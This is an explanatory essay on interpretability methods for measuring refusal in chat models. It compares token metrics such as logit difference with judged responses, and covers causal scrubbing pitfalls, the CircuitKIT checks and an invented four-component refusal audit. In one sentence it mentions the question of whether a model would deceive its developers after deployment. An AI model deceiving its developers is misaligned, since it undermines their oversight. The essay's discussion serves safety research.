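Logit differences and refusal rates have different units, so a researcher can't compare the sizes of effects on them without converting one into the other. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) describes a way to calibrate a similar conversion, from gradient estimates to the effects of full-sized interventions. The researcher runs a few real interventions, fits a correction and tests it on interventions not used in the fitting. In one experiment, multiplying the estimates by a single scaling factor raised the share of variance they explained from 82 to 96 per cent.

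A researcher could calibrate a token metric against judged text in the same way. Suppose three ablations lower the log-odds of a refusal opening by 1, 2 and 4, and lower the refusal rate by 8, 15 and 31 percentage points. At about 8 points per unit, a fourth ablation that lowers the log-odds by 3 should lower the refusal rate by about 23 points. If the rate falls by only 2, the conversion doesn't work for that ablation, even though it fitted the first three.

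The condition compares averages, so a proxy can satisfy it even when individual responses change. If an ablation makes the model answer 50 requests it used to refuse and refuse 50 it used to answer, the refusal rate stays the same, and the proxy might too. König and colleagues also leave aside whether the target captures the concept of interest. A token metric could predict a judge's labels perfectly and still be useless for measuring harmful help if those labels depend only on whether a response contains an apology.

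### Assumptions that papers leave out

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers often make causal claims without stating the assumptions behind them. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits, and that the metric reflects the property of interest ("metric sufficiency"). A high faithfulness score doesn't establish any of them.

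To see how common the problem is, one coder first examined ten papers, deliberately chosen to cover several methods. None had a section setting out its assumptions. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions the claim needs, and three more partly did so. The other two were about how such scores can fail.

Two coders then classified 30 papers, using only titles, abstracts and publication details. They agreed on 77 per cent of papers about whether a score had replaced an assumption, with a kappa of 0.43 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A score had replaced an assumption in 19 or 26 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements. For how far each paper disclosed its assumptions, kappa was only 0.26.

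Lin and Liu emphasise that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders read only the abstracts of those papers, so they couldn't have seen such a section. The evidence for this comes from the ten-paper audit, which searched the main texts. Lin and Liu don't offer either audit as an estimate for the whole field.

A paper without such a section may still have tested its assumptions. Wang and colleagues reported that the indirect-object circuit has backup heads that take over when the regular ones fail. This is evidence about parallel pathways, a concern that Lin and Liu write was never addressed by Wang and colleagues. However, Wang and colleagues didn't present the backup heads as a limit on their causal claim.

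Lin and Liu also sketch what a better version of the indirect-object paper would disclose. The sketch lists the assumption that logit difference captures the behaviour, but promises tests only for the other two. Their general recommendation is stricter. For every core assumption, a paper should provide a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption fails, or a description of the finding that would count against it. For a refusal metric, that finding could be an intervention that changes the metric a lot but leaves the written responses as unhelpful as before.

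### Rival explanations and useful proxies

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), also in a paper titled *Position*, ask for more than disclosure. They argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out rival explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the target.

Suppose removing a direction makes a model much less likely to write "I can't". The direction might control whether the model refuses, or only whether it uses that phrase. Removing it might also have damaged the model so badly that it no longer writes sentences. The metric would fall in all three cases, so testing more prompts with it can't show which explanation is right. Reading twenty responses could be enough, because the model would give real help in the first case, refuse with different wording in the second, and write gibberish in the third.

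Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show how much different kinds of evidence support.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from that layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes the refusal rate | This intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will extend to new jailbreaks |
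| A particular change would have made the model refuse one jailbroken prompt | The claim holds for that run | The same change works on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for each. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Joshi and colleagues inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so they call these mismatches potential gaps rather than errors.

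Nanda and colleagues (2025) argue, more pragmatically, that researchers should choose proxy tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal. Researchers should then judge progress by behaviour on those tasks, rather than by internal scores such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations. Joshi and colleagues summarise and criticise this view.

Testing whether a tool can recover a planted secret has a clear advantage over much existing practice. Joshi and colleagues note that automated scores for feature explanations can be high even for random structure. If the goal is to find out what a model is hiding, a tool that passes this test has at least done a similar task, whether or not anyone understands why it worked.

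Joshi and colleagues reply that the pragmatic view assumes that what works on a proxy also works on the target, which is the point in doubt. If it doesn't, success on the proxy brings a researcher no closer to the goal. They cite classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, which did well on familiar data but failed when the data changed.

For refusal, the disagreement makes little practical difference, since researchers on either side would generate responses and read them. It matters more when nobody can observe the target, as when the question is whether a model would deceive its developers after deployment. A pragmatist can add more proxies, and more varied ones, but can't check the final inference from the proxies to the target. Joshi and colleagues want guarantees about what the evidence can determine, and they admit that the strongest kind is exceptionally difficult to obtain.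 Their condition is easier to use for planning a test, because a researcher can list the rival explanations beforehand and check that at least one possible result would count against each.

### Average performance or every output

Researchers also disagree about how closely an explanation has to match the model. This dispute arose over causal scrubbing, which tests hypotheses about a model's internal computation. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the model. A program then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies the swap makes no difference. If a step supposedly checks only whether a number is above 3, an activation computed from 8 can replace one computed from 5. If the hypothesis is right, the swaps should leave performance unchanged.

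*Causal scrubbing* measures performance by average loss, the model's average error. A hypothesis scores 100 per cent if the loss stays the same after the swaps, and 0 if it rises to the level produced by shuffling the correct answers.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) shows that a false hypothesis can score 100 per cent. In its example, a model is meant to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, but it adds 2 to every total. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number, so scrubbing replaces that number at random.

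| Last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |

The average error is 2 both before and after the swaps, although the output changed in half of the cases. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation. They expect it to be more likely when the model does badly at the task, because the swaps can then more easily improve some answers while making others worse.

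One commenter on the post objected to comparing average losses, because two networks can have the same average loss and give very different answers. The commenter wanted to compare the original and scrubbed outputs directly, for instance with KL divergence. In the example above, this would expose the false hypothesis, because the output changes by an average of 1. Comparing losses case by case would expose it too, but can miss other changes, since an answer that is 2 too high has the same error as one that is 2 too low.

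A defender of average loss replied that researchers sometimes want to explain the average itself. They might want to know why a model does well on a test set so they can predict whether it will do well elsewhere. A model's outputs also contain random interference between its internal features, and KL divergence penalises an explanation for leaving that out. The developers similarly argue that matching every output would mean explaining the noise in an untrained model that does nothing interesting.

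The critic answered that a rule with no effect on the average for one set of prompts could be essential on another, and that a leftover memorised pattern could cause failures there. An explanation that omits them as noise would then make wrong predictions about new prompts.

For safety claims, the critic has the stronger case, because people usually want to know how a model will respond to requests that nobody has tested. The average refusal rate can also stay the same when a model starts refusing some requests and stops refusing others. But the defender is right that a full KL comparison counts many irrelevant changes.

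Comparing labels request by request avoids both problems. The researcher checks whether the original and altered models refuse the same requests, ignoring differences in wording. Because of sampling, even the original model may refuse a request in one run and answer it in another, so the researcher also needs to compare two sets of runs from the original. If those differ on 8 per cent of requests, a 10 per cent difference between the original and altered models is weak evidence that the alteration changed which requests are refused.

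### Six checks with one metric

Reporting several scores together is a common safeguard against relying too heavily on one. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library that runs six checks on a circuit:

- **Causal patching** pushes everything outside the circuit towards its activations on a corrupted prompt.
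- **Ablation** removes everything outside the circuit outright.
- **Stability** compares circuits found from different samples of prompts.
- **Robustness** repeats the patching check on changed prompts, such as paraphrases.
- **Baseline comparison** tests the circuit against others of the same size, including random ones.
- **Generalisation** tests the circuit on a related task.

The checks can give very different results. Seth and colleagues ran six search methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and compared each method's top 15 components with 15 heads from the published circuit.

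| Search method | Patching score | Ablation score | Published heads recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |
| Information bottleneck | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

A researcher who reported only patching results would see no difference between the three EAP methods. Contextual decomposition did well on both scores without finding any of the published heads, because most of its top components were MLPs. ACDC's low scores are partly due to the set-up, which fixed the circuit size that ACDC normally determines itself.

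These disagreements come from different interventions, not different metrics. Five of the six checks use a single task metric, logit difference by default. The stability check compares component scores from repeated searches, and the recommended search method also calculates those scores from the task metric.

A circuit for refusal could therefore pass all six checks and explain only the first word of the response. If the metric is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure", a set of heads that controls this choice might reproduce the model's score, reappear in repeated searches, still work when the prompts are paraphrased, outperform random heads and work on a second set of harmful requests. None of those results would show what the model writes after the first word. CircuitKIT lets users supply their own metrics, including ones that score generated text, but users have to write the code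 for those metrics.

### Confirming a result on generated text

A second metric helps most when its errors have different causes from the first metric's. Logit difference and log probability both measure only the next token, so their agreement adds little evidence about the rest of a response. Geng and colleagues found many pairs of circuits that three token-level metrics all ranked wrongly. Generated text can reveal a changed opening, a refusal that turns into help, or a response that degenerates into repetition.

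As with letter scores for steering, researchers can still use a token metric to narrow the search to a short list of components. They can then test those components by generating full responses to new requests, using the same strength of intervention. A judge should label refusals and harmful help separately, and people should check a sample of its labels on responses from the altered model, because the judge may make different mistakes there than on responses from the original model.

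The test should also include harmless requests. In a small simulated system, Erramilli found that an intervention could improve the state it targeted while disturbing another. Similarly, a steering vector that increases refusals of harmful requests might also make the model refuse requests for recipes.

Small samples make it easy to conclude wrongly that the text didn't change. With 50 independent responses from each version of a model and a refusal rate near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference is about 20 points. With 400 responses from each, it is about 7 points.

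### A refusal audit with four outcomes

Suppose an auditor wants to know which components make a chat model refuse to help with serious crimes. The token metric is the probability that a response opens with a refusal phrase. To measure the text itself, the auditor generates one response to each of 400 harmful requests, and a judge that agrees well with human readers labels each one. The auditor then removes four components, one at a time. The following results are invented and cover the four possible combinations.

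| Component removed | Refusal opening | Responses refused | Responses with harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 82% | 10% |
| A | 15% | 20% | 68% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| C | 79% | 45% | 44% |
| D | 81% | 81% | 10% |

Removing A changes both the token metric and the text, so the auditor can conclude that removing A makes the model refuse less and help more on requests like these. The rise in harmful help is important evidence because if refusals had fallen to 20 per cent and harmful help had stayed at 10 per cent, most responses would have been neither refusals nor harmful help, and damage to the model would be a more likely explanation.

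The result for A doesn't show what A does. A might represent the harmfulness of a request or the decision to refuse, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separate directions, or other components might depend on its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel from neuroscience. Temporarily silencing one brain region in a zebra finch immediately disrupts its song, but a bird with permanent damage to the same region recovers its song. The immediate effect comes partly from disruption to regions downstream, so it can't by itself show what the silenced region does.

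For B, the opening probability falls by 70 points but the refusal rate falls by only 2, with a margin of error of about 5. This is evidence that B affects how refusals begin, but it does not show that B is part of the mechanism that withholds harmful help. The auditor should read some responses before accepting this conclusion, in case the judge has missed a change, such as refusals that now contain useful hints.

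Removing C doesn't change the token metric, and the model opens with a refusal as often as before, but the share of responses with harmful help more than quadruples. Many responses might now begin "I can't recommend this, but" and go on to give instructions. The auditor can claim that C helps prevent harmful responses, but should treat any circuit found with the token metric as incomplete. To study C further, the auditor needs a metric for a later point in the response, such as the probability of "but" after the first sentence.

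Removing D changes neither. This supports the narrow claim that removing D on its own probably doesn't shift the average refusal rate by more than about 6 points in either direction. D could still matter if another component takes over when D is missing, which the auditor can test by removing both. The auditor should also check whether the model still refuses the same requests, since new refusals could offset lost ones and leave the average unchanged.

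The opening metric is right about A but wrong about B and C, so its agreement on A doesn't justify trusting it for every component. An automated search using that metric would keep A and B and discard C and D. Generating text for the components it kept would show that B is a false positive, but the auditor would miss C because nobody would test it.

To look for components like C, the auditor also has to generate text for some of the discarded components. If 5 per cent of the discarded components affect refusal as strongly as C does, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.
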